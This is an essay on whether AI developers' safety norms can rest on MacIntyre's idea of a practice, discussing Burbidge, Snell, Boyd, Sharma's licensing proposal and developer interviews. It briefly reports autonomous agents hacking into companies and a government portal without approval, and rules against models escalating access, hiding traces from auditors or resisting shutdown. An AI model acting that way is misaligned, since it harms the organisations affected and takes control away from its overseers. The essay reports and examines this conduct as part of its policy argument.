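# Professional Codes and Internal Standards as Grounds for AI Developers' Safety Norms

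## What does it mean to ground safety norms in a practice?

Safety norms for artificial intelligence (AI) developers are standards of conduct on matters such as what to test before release, what to report and what not to build. One way to argue for these norms is to derive them from a general theory of what is good or right. Some philosophers start instead from the work itself. They hold that building AI, like treating patients or designing bridges, has its own standards of good work, and that a developer who takes those standards seriously already has a reason to build safely. Much of their vocabulary comes from Alasdair MacIntyre's *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an extract from chapter 14 of his book *After Virtue*.

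Dominic Burbidge of the University of Oxford made a confident case of this kind in *AI Ethics Is Simpler Than You Think*, published in Fall 2025 in The New Atlantis, an American magazine about technology and society. He argues that regulators cannot work out abstract rules for AI and then impose them on its builders, because the ethics of AI will emerge "in the very practice of programming". He leaves room for hard ethical rules and for punishing people who use AI badly, such as makers of deep-fake pornography. But he objects that an AI ethics without the designers at its centre can only react to what they have already done.

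### Burbidge's quarrel with Snell

Burbidge was answering the philosopher R. J. Snell, whose *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (2024) had appeared in the same magazine a year earlier. Snell was criticizing Brendan McCord, a technology entrepreneur and founder of the nonprofit Cosmos Institute. McCord had proposed philosophy as a "third way" between people who fear that AI will end humanity and people who want to speed up its development, and he wanted to use reason to judge among the competing views.

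Snell objects that this kind of reason can find the means to a goal but cannot help us decide which goals are worth having. An umpire who understands only the physics of a moving ball cannot do the job, which requires knowing what the game is for. Anyone who wants to weigh the benefits and harms of AI therefore needs a "thick" account of the human good, one with definite commitments about human nature and purpose, and people rarely all agree on such an account. Snell recommends the Aristotelian tradition but concedes that it is one among others and that many people will find it false or outdated.

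Burbidge accepts much of this. He agrees that a narrow, Enlightenment idea of reason cannot settle what it means to be human, but denies that developers have to settle it. He argues that AI is a tool, so the question is how people should make and use it well, and people answer similar questions about other activities all the time. He calls AI "a simple and limited instrument" whose only novelty is machine learning, a method that finds patterns in large data sets and generates optimised responses to them. People can choose whether to use this method for a task, so he considers the design of machine-learning techniques an activity comparable to chess, painting or science.

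Each of those activities has norms that define what counts as doing it well. A scientist must produce repeatable results and report the methods honestly. Laws against theft and harassment also apply to scientists, but they don't define what makes a good scientist. Burbidge adds that programmers depend heavily on one another, as open-source software shows, and that human beings design every AI program, so responsibility always remains with the people who make and use it.

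Burbidge's argument depends heavily on the premise that AI is a simple tool. He grants that if AI were an all-purpose tool of ever-expanding scope, Snell would be right and AI would need an all-encompassing ethics, but he gives several reasons for thinking it is not such a tool. He argues that exponential curves such as Moore's law, on the number of transistors in a circuit, track the reworking of an old invention. A technology can find new uses and still have limits, as wartime radar did when it led to the microwave oven. He also attributes much of AI's apparent spread to relabelling. Wikipedia's editors began to describe ChatGPT as an AI chatbot in February 2023, the day after Meta released a rival model, although the underlying mechanism had not changed.

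This is the weakest part of the essay. Relabelling may explain some of the talk about AI, but it does not explain what the systems do when someone runs them. In September 2026 Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division, published a draft code that forbids its models to start goals of their own, escalate their access, hide traces of their actions from human auditors or keep working after their authorisation expires (Help Net Security, *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models*, 2026). A microwave oven does not need such rules. Burbidge assumes that AI is a tool under human direction, whereas Microsoft treats human direction as something its engineers still have to secure.

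His main idea may survive the loss. MacIntyre's conditions for a practice concern the activity and the people in it, and physics meets them no matter how powerful the technologies it makes possible. But the more a technology affects other people's lives, the less likely it seems that its makers can find every norm they need in their own trade.

Burbidge raises two doubts himself. Programming does not have a long tradition, though that may change with time. It is also not yet clear that programmers are extending anyone's understanding of the ends their work serves, as MacIntyre's definition of a practice requires. On the second point, he concedes that programmers need philosophy to think through what they are doing, and he points to joint degrees such as Oxford's in computer science and philosophy.

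Snell could fairly ask whether this gives the game away. If programmers need philosophy to know what programming is for, the ethics seems to come from the philosophy. Burbidge's answer, so far as he gives one, is that philosophy's job is "helping us find the ethics within the practice itself". Philosophers would then put into words standards that the work already has. That is a real distinction, though a hard one to police, since a philosopher who sets out to describe a trade's standards can easily improve them along the way. (Brian J. A. Boyd's reply to Burbidge, *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* (2026), turns on a different worry, that virtuous programmers also need companies that welcome their virtue.)

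### MacIntyre's account of a practice

Burbidge and Snell both appeal to MacIntyre but draw on different parts of his work. MacIntyre develops the concept of a virtue in three stages, starting with practices, then the shape of a whole human life, then moral traditions, and each stage presupposes the earlier ones. A tradition, for him, is a continuing argument across generations about what a practice or a life is for. Burbidge works almost entirely with practices, while Snell is interested in traditions and in MacIntyre's claim that ethics makes no sense without some idea of what human beings could become.

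In MacIntyre's special sense, a practice is a "coherent and complex form of socially established cooperative human activity" with goods internal to it, which people realise by trying to meet the activity's standards of excellence. These standards are "appropriate to, and partially definitive of," the activity, so someone who ignored them altogether would be doing something else. In a practice, people who strive to meet the standards also extend their powers to achieve excellence and their conceptions of the ends and goods involved.

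MacIntyre counts football, architecture and farming as practices, but not throwing a football with skill, bricklaying or planting turnips. Physics, chemistry, biology, history, painting, music and chess also qualify, while tic-tac-toe does not. A set of technical skills is never a practice on its own, even when the skills serve a single purpose and people enjoy using them. Sinnicks (2014), in *Practices, Governance, and Politics*, explains that practices must be complex because very simple activities cannot stretch people's capacities enough to matter morally. He also warns against applying the concept too broadly, and notes that MacIntyre could be wrong about particular cases.

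MacIntyre's story about chess illustrates the idea of an internal good. An adult wants to teach chess to a very bright seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn it but badly wants sweets. The adult offers the child sweets for playing once a week and more for winning, and always plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child plays to win. But while sweets are the only reason for playing, the child has every reason to cheat, provided the cheating succeeds. The adult hopes that the child will in time come to want things that chess itself offers, such as a certain kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. A child who cheats after that point defeats only himself or herself.

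The sweets are an external good. So are money, status and prestige, which are attached to chess by social accident and can always be gained in other ways. External goods, once won, belong to somebody, and typically the more one person has, the less there is for others. Internal goods are available only through chess or a game of that specific kind, and only people with experience of the game can recognise them. Achieving them also benefits others. MacIntyre writes that when Turner transformed the painting of the sea, his achievement enriched everyone who took part in the practice.

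For AI developers, external goods include salary, company shares and a reputation for shipping quickly. An engineer who runs a safety evaluation only because the launch depends on a pass has the same reason to game it as the child has to cheat. An engineer who wants to know whether the system is safe has no such reason, because a rigged pass would not show whether it is.

The internal goods of software work are harder to identify. A programmer writing in the London Review of Books in 2026 describes complete absorption and compares writing software to carpentry. This is suggestive evidence at best. Many activities give the pleasure of absorption, and MacIntyre expressly denies that enjoying a skill for its own sake turns it into a practice. The comparison with carpentry is closer to what he means, because a craft has standards by which even an absorbed worker can be judged to have done the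 job badly.

Those standards have authority over newcomers. To enter a practice, MacIntyre writes, is to accept "the inadequacy of my own performance" when judged by them. A listener who refuses to admit that others hear better will never come to appreciate Bartók's last quartets. The standards are open to criticism, and practitioners do revise them, but beginners have to learn the best the field has achieved before they can improve on it.

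MacIntyre argues that every practice needs the virtues of justice, courage and honesty, because people can learn from one another in this way only if they give credit where it is due, take the risks the work demands and face the facts about their own shortcomings. Practices also need organisations to sustain them, which MacIntyre calls institutions. His examples are chess clubs, laboratories, universities and hospitals. Institutions deal in money, power and status, and so put constant pressure on the practices they house. In AI development, the institution is usually a company.

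### External theories, professions and codes

Sinnicks thinks this appeals to ethicists because they need not pick an independently plausible moral theory and then apply it to one perplexing situation after another. Such a theory would be an external theory of value, meaning a general account of what is good or right that people can justify without reference to any particular activity. Utilitarianism, which judges conduct by its effects on everyone's welfare, is the usual example. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) applies external theories to AI. It starts from theories such as Kant's ethics of duty, under which a system that deceives people is unethical even if no harm results, and connects that theory with rights-based guidelines and with laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

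Suppose a team's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities shortly before launch, and a manager suggests leaving the result out of the published report. A Kantian objects that the omission would deceive readers. A utilitarian estimates the harm that might follow. Someone who argues from the practice points out that a report without the failed tests is bad research, and that everyone on the team knew this before anyone brought up ethics. All three may reach the same verdict, but they differ over what makes it correct.

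A profession is an occupation whose members organise around shared standards of conduct that go beyond what law, the market and ordinary morality demand. The concept partly overlaps with MacIntyre's concept of a practice. Medicine is both a practice and a profession, while chess is a practice that most players pursue unpaid and without a professional oath. A code of ethics sets out the standards of a profession or an association in writing. Software engineers have had such codes for years from the ACM and the IEEE, two large associations of computing and engineering professionals.

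Writing a code down does not make anyone follow it. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025), on designs that manipulate users, says it is an open question whether and how well people in the software industry have adopted the two codes. It links this doubt to the worry about "ethics washing", the use of ethical language in place of ethical conduct. A field may also have exacting standards that its members teach by example and never write down, and these count for more in an argument from practice than a written code that no one reads.

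*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) uses MacIntyre's definition of a practice for a different purpose, to study how AI systems and the practices of the places that adopt them shape each other. On that approach, the practice would be, for example, a teacher's or a nurse's, and the developer does not take part in it. Burbidge and those who agree with him are concerned with the developer's own work.

### Codes for developers and codes for models

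In the AI industry, a "code" can set standards for developers or describe how a company wants its models to behave. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is mainly the second kind, although its name might suggest a rulebook for staff. Microsoft AI released the 37-page draft on 14 September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The company opened a six-week public consultation and plans to publish a revised version late in 2026 to guide model development from 2027. It has not yet trained any model on the draft.

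Microsoft's code governs the conduct of software. According to Help Net Security, a model must put the code first, then the policies of the business that operates it, then the user's instructions. Operators and users can customise a model's behaviour within limits, but they cannot enable help with chemical or nuclear weapons, or remove the requirement that a model respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that models must also not claim consciousness or feelings, because Microsoft says training systems to imitate such states makes them harder to control.

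Microsoft keeps the rules for its own development work in a separate document, the Responsible AI Standard. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the company writes that it redesigned the standard this year so that the requirements can adapt to new capabilities and risks while applying consistently to everything it develops and deploys. The two documents overlap a little, since Microsoft also addresses the draft code to its model-training teams and promises safety evaluations and reviews of the models. Still, an engineer who treats colleagues' warnings with contempt could train a model that follows every provision of the draft, and other rules would govern the engineer's conduct.

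A code for models therefore matters only indirectly to the argument from practice. If good engineers would not release a system that resists shutdown, a rule against resisting shutdown reflects a standard for engineers. But a company wrote this rule, and a company is an institution in MacIntyre's sense, with money and status at stake, so Microsoft's adoption of the rule does not show that good practice requires it. One of the consultation's questions also leads back to Snell. ITPro reports that Microsoft asked the public how to be "more concrete about the meaning of 'human flourishing'", and nobody can make that phrase very concrete without some account of the human good.

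### The argument in four premises

The position that Burbidge sketches becomes easier to test once its parts are separate. It rests on four premises:

1. AI development is a practice with its own standards of excellence.
2. Those standards, taken seriously, call for safe conduct.
3. Practitioners have moral reason to meet them.
4. That reason does not depend on a theory of value from outside the practice.

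If all four are true, AI developers have a moral reason to work safely, and they can recognise it without first agreeing on what is valuable in general. That would be very useful, because people in the field hold very different moral views.

Premise 1 is a claim about what AI developers actually do, and MacIntyre's definition supplies the test. Burbidge's two doubts both bear on it.

Premise 2 could fail even if premise 1 holds, because a practice might have demanding standards that have little to do with danger. Burbidge, for example, proposes norms of collaborative sharing and wants programmers to work close to the people who use their products, including medical and legal specialists. These are plausible standards of good programming, but neither is obviously a safety norm. Free sharing could even be dangerous if someone shared a hacking tool.

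*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers better candidates: that others can independently replicate a finding, that a claim survives adversarial challenge, and that researchers register their hypotheses in advance. These are all ordinary norms of good science. But the paper also argues that AI research rewards novelty and rapid publication and so tends to undervalue extreme risks, and that safety research therefore needs to be much more rigorous. A defender of premise 2 will reply that those rewards are external goods that pull researchers away from the field's real standards, while a critic will take them as good evidence of what the standards are.

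Premise 3 moves from doing good work to acting rightly, and the authority of standards within an activity is not enough to support that step. A chess player who neglects the endgame plays badly but wrongs nobody. MacIntyre makes the connection through justice, courage and honesty, which he thinks every practice needs. But he adds that great violinists can be vicious and great chess players mean-spirited, since they can rely on the virtues of others. So a person can excel in a practice without being good, and a defender of premise 3 has to explain why a developer who does this is still failing to do something they morally ought to do.

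Premise 4 separates the argument from more familiar kinds of professional ethics. A utilitarian could accept premises 1 to 3 and add that developers should meet their field's standards because doing so prevents suffering. Premise 4 allows people to believe this but denies that it is a necessary support. The premise can be read modestly, to mean that developers can know what they ought to do without consulting a theory, or ambitiously, to mean that no theory is needed even to justify what they know. Burbidge's remarks about philosophy fit the modest reading better. MacIntyre does not clearly support the ambitious reading because, as Sinnicks points out, his later work ultimately bases the virtues on distinctively human needs and capacities.

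The ambitious reading is also the one accused of relativism, which here means the view that a norm is correct only relative to a group's standards and that no standard can rank one group's norms above another's. Critics say that if AI developers' standards need no outside support, then safe conduct is whatever AI developers happen to accept, and a more reckless field would be equally justified in having more reckless norms. According to *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacIntyre later wrote two books about the role of traditions in judgments of truth and falsity. His defence against the charge of relativism draws on them.

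## Do AI developers have a practice that could carry such norms?

Burbidge's argument depends on AI development being a practice in MacIntyre's sense. He had doubts about this himself, because programming has a short tradition and its ends are uncertain. In The New Atlantis he treats the short tradition as something that "just needs time" and considers the uncertainty about ends more important.

### Tradition and ends

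A field's age alone does little to settle whether it is a practice, since MacIntyre sets no minimum and molecular biology is less than a century old. A more useful question is whether beginners in AI inherit anything from earlier researchers. The field's main methods have changed within a single career. Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on large data sets, became dominant only after 2012 and made obsolete much of what experts knew about designing features by hand. But some standards survived. Researchers before and after 2012 agreed that nobody should judge a model by its score on its training data, and a newcomer who does this has done bad work, however high the score.

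The pandemic supplies better evidence that such standards exist. Within months of the outbreak, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose COVID-19, predict its spread or help care for patients. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) describes reviews of these tools. One covered 731 systems and found five prognostic tools that performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias. Another covered 62 and judged none fit for clinical use. Researchers found "basic errors" in how developers had trained or tested the tools, and some tools had gone from design to deployment within four weeks.

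Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, tells this story to show that AI engineers need discipline. It also supports Burbidge's argument. An error is basic only if the field already knows how to avoid it, so the developers fell short of standards that belonged to their own work.

Whether the field is extending its conception of its ends is harder to judge, but medicine offers an example of such a change. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, traces it through the American Medical Association's code of ethics. The first version, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and stressed a paternalistic duty to maximise benefits to patients and minimise harms. The profession later recognised other duties, most notably respect for a patient's autonomy. Doctors became better at curing people, but they also changed their view of what treating someone well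 involves, so a doctor who cured people without asking them might have counted as a good doctor in 1847 and would not today.

Tricia Griffin, who studies the ethics of AI development, interviewed 40 developers in 2022, and two of them described similar changes. A machine-learning specialist remembered the early papers on bias as an eye-opener, because until then developers had only been running data experiments. A research scientist had seen guidance on race reverse. It once advised against collecting data on race that a product did not need, but now it encourages companies to make sure that a product works equally well for people of every race. To check this, a developer may have to infer race from other data, which raises its own ethical problems.

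Both remarks are about what makes a system good, beyond its accuracy. But there are only two of them, and they don't show how much of the change developers brought about themselves. Medicine would also fail a very strict requirement that practitioners bring about such change themselves. Mittelstadt notes that abuses such as those in the Tuskegee syphilis study prompted some of medicine's best-known research rules.

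The question is also harder to answer because "AI development" covers several kinds of work. Burbidge moves freely between programming in general and the design of machine-learning techniques. Mittelstadt points out that AI developers come from disciplines with different histories and moral obligations, and that treating them as a single vocation would oversimplify. MacIntyre's examples suggest how to divide them. Machine-learning research resembles the sciences on his list, and designing a large system resembles architecture. Labelling thousands of training images to a fixed recipe is more like planting turnips, which he does not count as a practice. So it is fairly plausible that researchers and the engineers who design systems have a practice, but much less plausible that the whole workforce does. Executives, who often belong to neither group, make many of the decisions about what a company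 releases.

Burbidge also wants the field to divide by subject, into medical-programmers, legal-programmers and linguist-programmers. He thinks digital technologists went overboard in trying to make one product for everyone to use at all times. Dividing the field would give each group clearer aims. A medical-programmer, for example, could share the doctor's aim of improving the patient's health. But the ethics would then come largely from medicine, which is a less striking conclusion than the one Burbidge set out to defend. The division would also leave out developers of general-purpose models, whose products have no single use that could supply an aim.

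### Four contrasts with medicine

Mittelstadt was worried about the spread of AI ethics statements, and was not writing about practices in MacIntyre's sense. By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published such statements, which had converged on principles closely resembling the four classic principles of medical ethics. People took the resemblance as a good sign, but Mittelstadt argued that principles had worked in medicine, to the extent they had, because medicine had four things that AI development lacked.

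Doctors disagree about what health is, but they share the aim of putting the patient's interests first. Professional codes and regulation make this a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. A company may build a system for an insurer, which uses it on people who never chose it, and the three parties may want different things. Companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. Mittelstadt grants that hospitals also have to balance their books, but says that strict regulation keeps them from sacrificing patients' interests to do so.

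That contrast still holds in 2026. In October, Sharma was still urging AI engineers to accept responsibilities to society that outrank profit, in an interview published by her university, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026). She would not need to propose such duties if engineers already had them.

Medicine also has a long professional history. Its standards run from the Hippocratic Oath to the Declarations of Geneva and Helsinki, and doctors have revised them after failures. Mittelstadt wrote that AI development had been through no comparable moments, and that the ACM and IEEE codes remained short and theoretical. He argued that progress would likely be slow because doctors often see the results of their decisions, while AI developers may never learn how theirs affected anyone, and distance from victims makes unethical conduct more likely.

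The point about distance has weakened. In the summer of 2026, as Gosier recounts, autonomous agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, another technology company, without approval from the people overseeing them. In the weeks before the interview, OpenAI's agents reportedly breached an Australian government health portal and tried to hack into the US Education Department's website. The developers could hardly call these consequences too remote to notice. Such incidents might change conduct in AI as research scandals did in medicine. But the medical scandals changed conduct because people wrote specific rules in response, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and a few months is too soon to expect that in AI.

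Mittelstadt's argument that AI lacks proven ways to turn principles into practice is the most dated of his claims. Medicine has ethics committees, accreditation, professional boards and a stock of precedents, so doctors rarely have to reason from broad principles. AI developers had little more than words such as "fairness". He also pointed out that people who agree that AI should be fair may understand fairness differently. Their agreement does not justify any particular test or threshold, so somebody has to defend each step from the principle to the requirement.

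Companies now take more of those steps. Microsoft, for example, has an internal standard with requirements for everything it develops and deploys. But a company's standard binds only its own staff, and its existence does not prove that it works. Standards shared across companies are less developed. Sharma calls the efforts of the ACM and NIST, the US standards institute, "threadbare" beside the manual that psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts worked on that manual for six years, testing draft criteria in the field and opening them to public comment.

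The last contrast is accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit, a disciplinary board and the loss of a licence. The ACM and the IEEE can do little more than expel a member, who can keep working because most countries require no licence to write software. Sharma adds that American courts have refused to hold computing specialists to a professional standard of care for much the same reason. In a 1992 case, a federal court in New Jersey reasoned that people trust professionals because codes and licensing requirements impose higher standards on them, and that this trust is unwarranted when no higher code binds a person.

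This is also still true of individual developers. Newer laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, place duties mainly on companies. In the recent White House agreement that Gosier mentions, the leaders of AI firms promised to police themselves.

These four gaps do not count equally against premise 1. MacIntyre regards chess as a practice even though it has no licences or malpractice suits. The gaps in aims and history matter most to whether AI development is a practice, and there Mittelstadt's evidence raises real doubts. Accountability matters instead because it affects whether people who know the standards of good work can keep to them when an employer would prefer otherwise.

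### What developers do when they are unsure

Griffin's doctoral thesis, the subject of Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, treats developers as professionals who make moral decisions with their code. Between February and October 2022, she interviewed the 40 developers for about 45 minutes each. She asked whether, in the previous five years, their work on data or models had ever left them unsure of the right course of action. Twenty-seven said it had, ten said it had not, and three were not asked.

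She then asked where they had gone, or would go, for help. Fifteen named colleagues or other team members, and eleven named their managers or said they would raise the matter through management. Nine said they had nowhere to go. Fewer mentioned friends and family, experts, mentors or social media, one developer would have asked the community the system affected, and nobody mentioned a code of ethics.

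The result is a problem for anyone who expects written codes to guide developers, and earlier research on the ACM's code, which Mittelstadt cites, points the same way. It is less of a problem for the argument from practice, because beginners in a living practice learn the standards from people who are better at the work, so colleagues are the right people to ask. The developers' preferences also fit this argument. All 38 who answered the question thought they should have some ethics training, but most disliked the idea of separate courses and preferred to deal with ethical questions in their daily work, ideally with help from specialists.

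Griffin and her co-authors concluded that developers could rarely find skilled and wise help within their own community. Eleven of the 40 developers had received no ethics training, and most of the others had been trained in compliance topics such as data security and privacy. A community whose members are as puzzled as its newcomers does not have the kind of authority over them that MacIntyre has in mind.

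The developers took some interest in ethics. Only three were unaware of the ethical debates in their field, and ten described those debates in some depth. But they lacked time and support. Some spoke of a "mad race" once a product met the legal requirements, and one said that getting anything to work took up most of a developer's attention. Others had managers who mainly wanted to know whether a decision would look bad in the press.

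Four people knew what was right but found they could not do it. Three left the team or the company. The fourth stayed but believed that companies blacklist people who openly dissent, even when the public admires them.

Forty people is a small sample for an international study, and people who volunteer to talk about ethics probably care about it more than most. The interviews also ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, when the industry was smaller than it is today. They are best read as evidence of how developers handled such questions without much public attention.

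Other studies suggest that developers draw the boundaries of their responsibility narrowly. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and academia, who often thought that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines lay outside their agency, capability or responsibility. Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to the way people build modern systems from many existing software modules, which pass through many hands before the product is finished. *This is Just a Prototype* (2020), a study of projects run like start-ups, found that developers felt most responsible for finding bugs and meeting project goals. They also had ethical concerns, but these did not affect how they worked.

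Finding bugs is at least a standard of good work. It becomes a safety standard once developers agree that harmful behaviour is a bug, and the interviews suggest that many had not thought of it as one.

When dozens or hundreds of people each build part of a system, it may harm someone even if nobody did anything seriously wrong. Philosophers call this "the problem of many hands". *Excuses, excuses* (Griffin et al., 2025) argues that developers should not be able to use it as an excuse. It also argues that the industry unjustifiably treats developers as central to its business but marginal as moral agents. The paper draws on MacIntyre's account of professional moral agency and Arthur Applbaum's work on adversarial professional roles. From existing interview studies, it concludes that developers do see themselves as responsible for more than their job descriptions.

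This seems to contradict what Widder and Nafus heard, but the two findings may be compatible. An engineer can accept in general that he is responsible for what he builds and still not know how to answer a guideline's question about harms three companies downstream. Griffin and her colleagues also say that developers lack a "robust community" to which they can submit their choices for ethical scrutiny. This seems to be the main weakness in the case for a practice, since surgeons and physicists also divide their work among many people but can still tell one another when it is bad.

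### Practices and the companies that house them

Developers find it hard to apply their standards at work, as MacIntyre would expect. The institution that keeps a practice going has to compete for money, status and power, and it rewards people with the same goods. A hospital that pays surgeons by the operation gives them a reason to operate on people who would do better without surgery.

MacIntyre concludes that the ideals of a practice are always vulnerable to the acquisitiveness of the institution, and that practitioners without justice, courage and truthfulness could not resist the institution's corrupting power. He also thinks that sustaining an institution well can have all the features of a practice, so he does not regard everyone who runs one as an enemy of the practice.

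AI development depends on its institutions more heavily than most of his examples do. A chess player who falls out with the club can still play chess, but a researcher who leaves on principle may have to give up the work, because few organisations can afford the computing power to train a leading model. The three developers who left their teams or companies may have kept their integrity, but their departures left their former colleagues with fewer people to argue with.

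Boyd bases his reply to Burbidge, published in The New Atlantis, on this part of MacIntyre. He agrees that AI ethics should begin with the people who write the code, but objects that Burbidge never explains who will employ his philosopher-technologists. Boyd thinks an ethics of practices works only when well-ordered institutions house those practices. The leaders of those institutions must also understand how the goods of their field relate to a good human life as a whole. To learn this, they have to take part in a wider tradition of moral inquiry, such as classical liberalism or Roman Catholicism.

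Boyd's main example is OpenAI, which its founders set up as a nonprofit with plans to open-source its work for the good of humanity. As it became a commercial and, in Boyd's view, power-maximising company, it pushed out many of the programmers who held to the original ideal. Boyd says this happened "of necessity". He offers no evidence that it had to happen, though MacIntyre would predict the pattern.

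Boyd's remedy is to found better companies, which would pursue profit only so far as it results from promoting human flourishing. He mentions Cosmos Holdings, an investment fund tied to the institute whose work started the exchange, and Magisterium AI, a company run by Catholic technologists. His own example of OpenAI makes this remedy hard to believe in, because OpenAI began with a public-spirited purpose and a legal form to match, and neither was enough. A company with Boyd's ideals would need investors, customers and computing power, and would face competitors without those ideals. He may still be right that good institutions are necessary, but he does not show how anyone could keep them good.

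His reply also creates a problem for the argument as a whole. If developers can follow the standards of their practice only under leaders who belong to a broader moral tradition, then the practice is not self-sufficient. Burbidge could accept that the tradition helps people behave well but deny that it makes their standards correct. Boyd seems to want more than that, since he also asks for a clearer account of flourishing in each tradition.

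### Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers

Sharma proposes organising the practice separately from the companies. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. Universities would add compulsory courses on safety, security and ethics, which few AI degrees now include. A federal licensing body would set qualifications, enforce technical and ethical standards and investigate complaints. A colleague could report an engineer who failed to check training data for privacy violations, for example. Penalties would range from retraining and fines to loss of the licence, and people harmed by shoddy work could sue the engineer for malpractice.

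She argues that this would shift some control from companies to engineers. A licence would help an engineer leave a large employer and attract investors to a new firm. In the October 2026 interview with Gosier, she put more weight on engineers who stay. A profession would let them dissent from an order without resigning, because they could say it breaks their professional standards and an association would protect them. The four developers in Griffin's study who could not do what they thought right had no such standards or association to appeal to.

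Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that a professional standard of care would work for AI engineers, because the field is young and its members do not agree on standards. Sharma replies that these are the very reasons to create a profession, which would use "latent expertise and good intentions" to help the discipline mature. This exchange bears on premise 1. If the expertise exists, a licensing board can write down what good engineers already know, such as how to avoid the basic errors in the COVID-19 tools. Where engineers do not yet know what good work is, the board will have to decide, and its rules will get their authority from the board and the law. Sharma can accept that, since she wants safer AI and does not need the norms to come from within the profession, but Burbidge cannot accept it so easily.

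Some economists and lawyers say that licensing raises barriers to entry without improving quality. Sharma concedes part of this. She says that professions protect themselves by lowering their own standards, failing to enforce them, or keeping newcomers out, and she admits that American state medical boards lack the money and staff to monitor doctors properly. She proposes a well-funded board, open disciplinary proceedings and lay members with an interest in enforcement. She would also give enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards.

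These remedies are sensible, but they address the worry about a self-serving guild better than the worry about a few powerful employers. The engineers best qualified to set standards for the most advanced models would mostly be current or recent employees of the companies that build them. Sharma relies on a government to design the board, though she says governments are prone to capture by the technology industry. Strengthening outside enforcement to deal with this makes the scheme look less like self-government by a practice.

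The scheme would also be slow. Sharma wrote in 2025 that it could take years, like most regulation. A year later she told Gosier that she had not expected "rogue AI" to arrive so soon, and that building a profession is not a quick fix like passing a licensing law, because engineers first need ways to meet, share information and learn from one another. She also thinks it is important to slow down AI development, but does not expect the United States to do so unless its competitors agree. Her comparison with other regulation is fair, but although licensing may be no slower than the alternatives, all of them could still be too slow.

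It is also unclear who would need a licence. Sharma exempts people doing academic research or open-source work because, she argues, they are not building systems for the public, just as a physician doing laboratory research is not practising medicine. The analogy is weak for open-source AI, because anyone can download a released model and use it the same day. She does allow that the exempted work may need another kind of regulation. She leaves it to the licensing body to decide whether compiling training data or testing a model counts as AI engineering. Testing is probably the more important of the two to include for safety, since a tester may be the first person to see that a system is dangerous.

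Mittelstadt suggested starting more narrowly, by licensing developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. This would be easier to set up, but it would need a list of risky uses, and a general-purpose model may not belong on any such list until someone uses it dangerously.

### Organising in 2026

AI developers have no licensing body yet, but in 2026 some began to act together across companies. The clearest case grew out of a dispute over military work. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Google and OpenAI were negotiating over similar work. Nearly a thousand of their current and former employees then signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", according to Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez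 Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire*. They asked both companies to refuse the same uses.

The signatories said they wrote jointly because they believed officials were trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a tactic that works only if neither knows where the other stands. People who worked for competitors recognised one another as colleagues and acted on it, which is a small example of the solidarity that Mittelstadt said nobody could take for granted in AI.

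The signatories' norms need not have come from the practice of AI development. Their objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons rest on views about liberty and killing that many people outside the field also hold. Engineers might know from their expertise that a model is too unreliable to aim a weapon, but a signatory who would still object to a perfectly reliable one is appealing to common morality or to politics. The letter is good evidence that developers share moral convictions, but weaker evidence that they share professional standards.

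The protest did not determine what the companies did, either. Clubic describes an earlier success in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract expire and published principles for its use of AI. This time OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon while officially keeping its own restrictions. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google later let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful use".

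Staff at Google DeepMind in the United Kingdom voted to unionise in May over military use, not pay. Lovely calls the vote a first for a frontier AI company. By early October, Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their companies.

Other workers organised over more ordinary concerns about how companies treated them. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, reports that more than 1,600 people at Meta signed a petition against a programme that collects data on employees' computer use to train AI models. More than 600 people whom Oracle had laid off asked in a letter for higher severance pay and longer healthcare cover. These complaints are legitimate, but resolving them would not necessarily make the workers any better at their work.

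The same people may want both a union and a profession, but the two do different jobs. A union bargains for its members, while a profession also holds its members to a standard and can discipline those who fall short.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* makes a safety case for unions, aimed at employees who would rather stay and fight than quit in protest. It mentions the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that already supports such employees and is looking into ways to do more. The post does not insist on a formal union, since American labour law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, and a "research council" might work as well. Staff could press for whistleblower protection, audits and properly staffed safety teams as workplace issues. They could also strike over other matters, but they would lose the legal protection against dismissal.

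One example in the post comes close to what Burbidge has in mind. OpenAI's leaders order researchers to adopt a model design that is harder to monitor, and the researchers refuse together. If the leaders reply that Anthropic will build it first, the organisers ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike as well. The objection draws on technical knowledge, since it takes an engineer to see why the design makes a model harder to monitor. Agreement between workers at the two companies also answers the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. The post adds that unions face less antitrust scrutiny than companies do when they make such deals.

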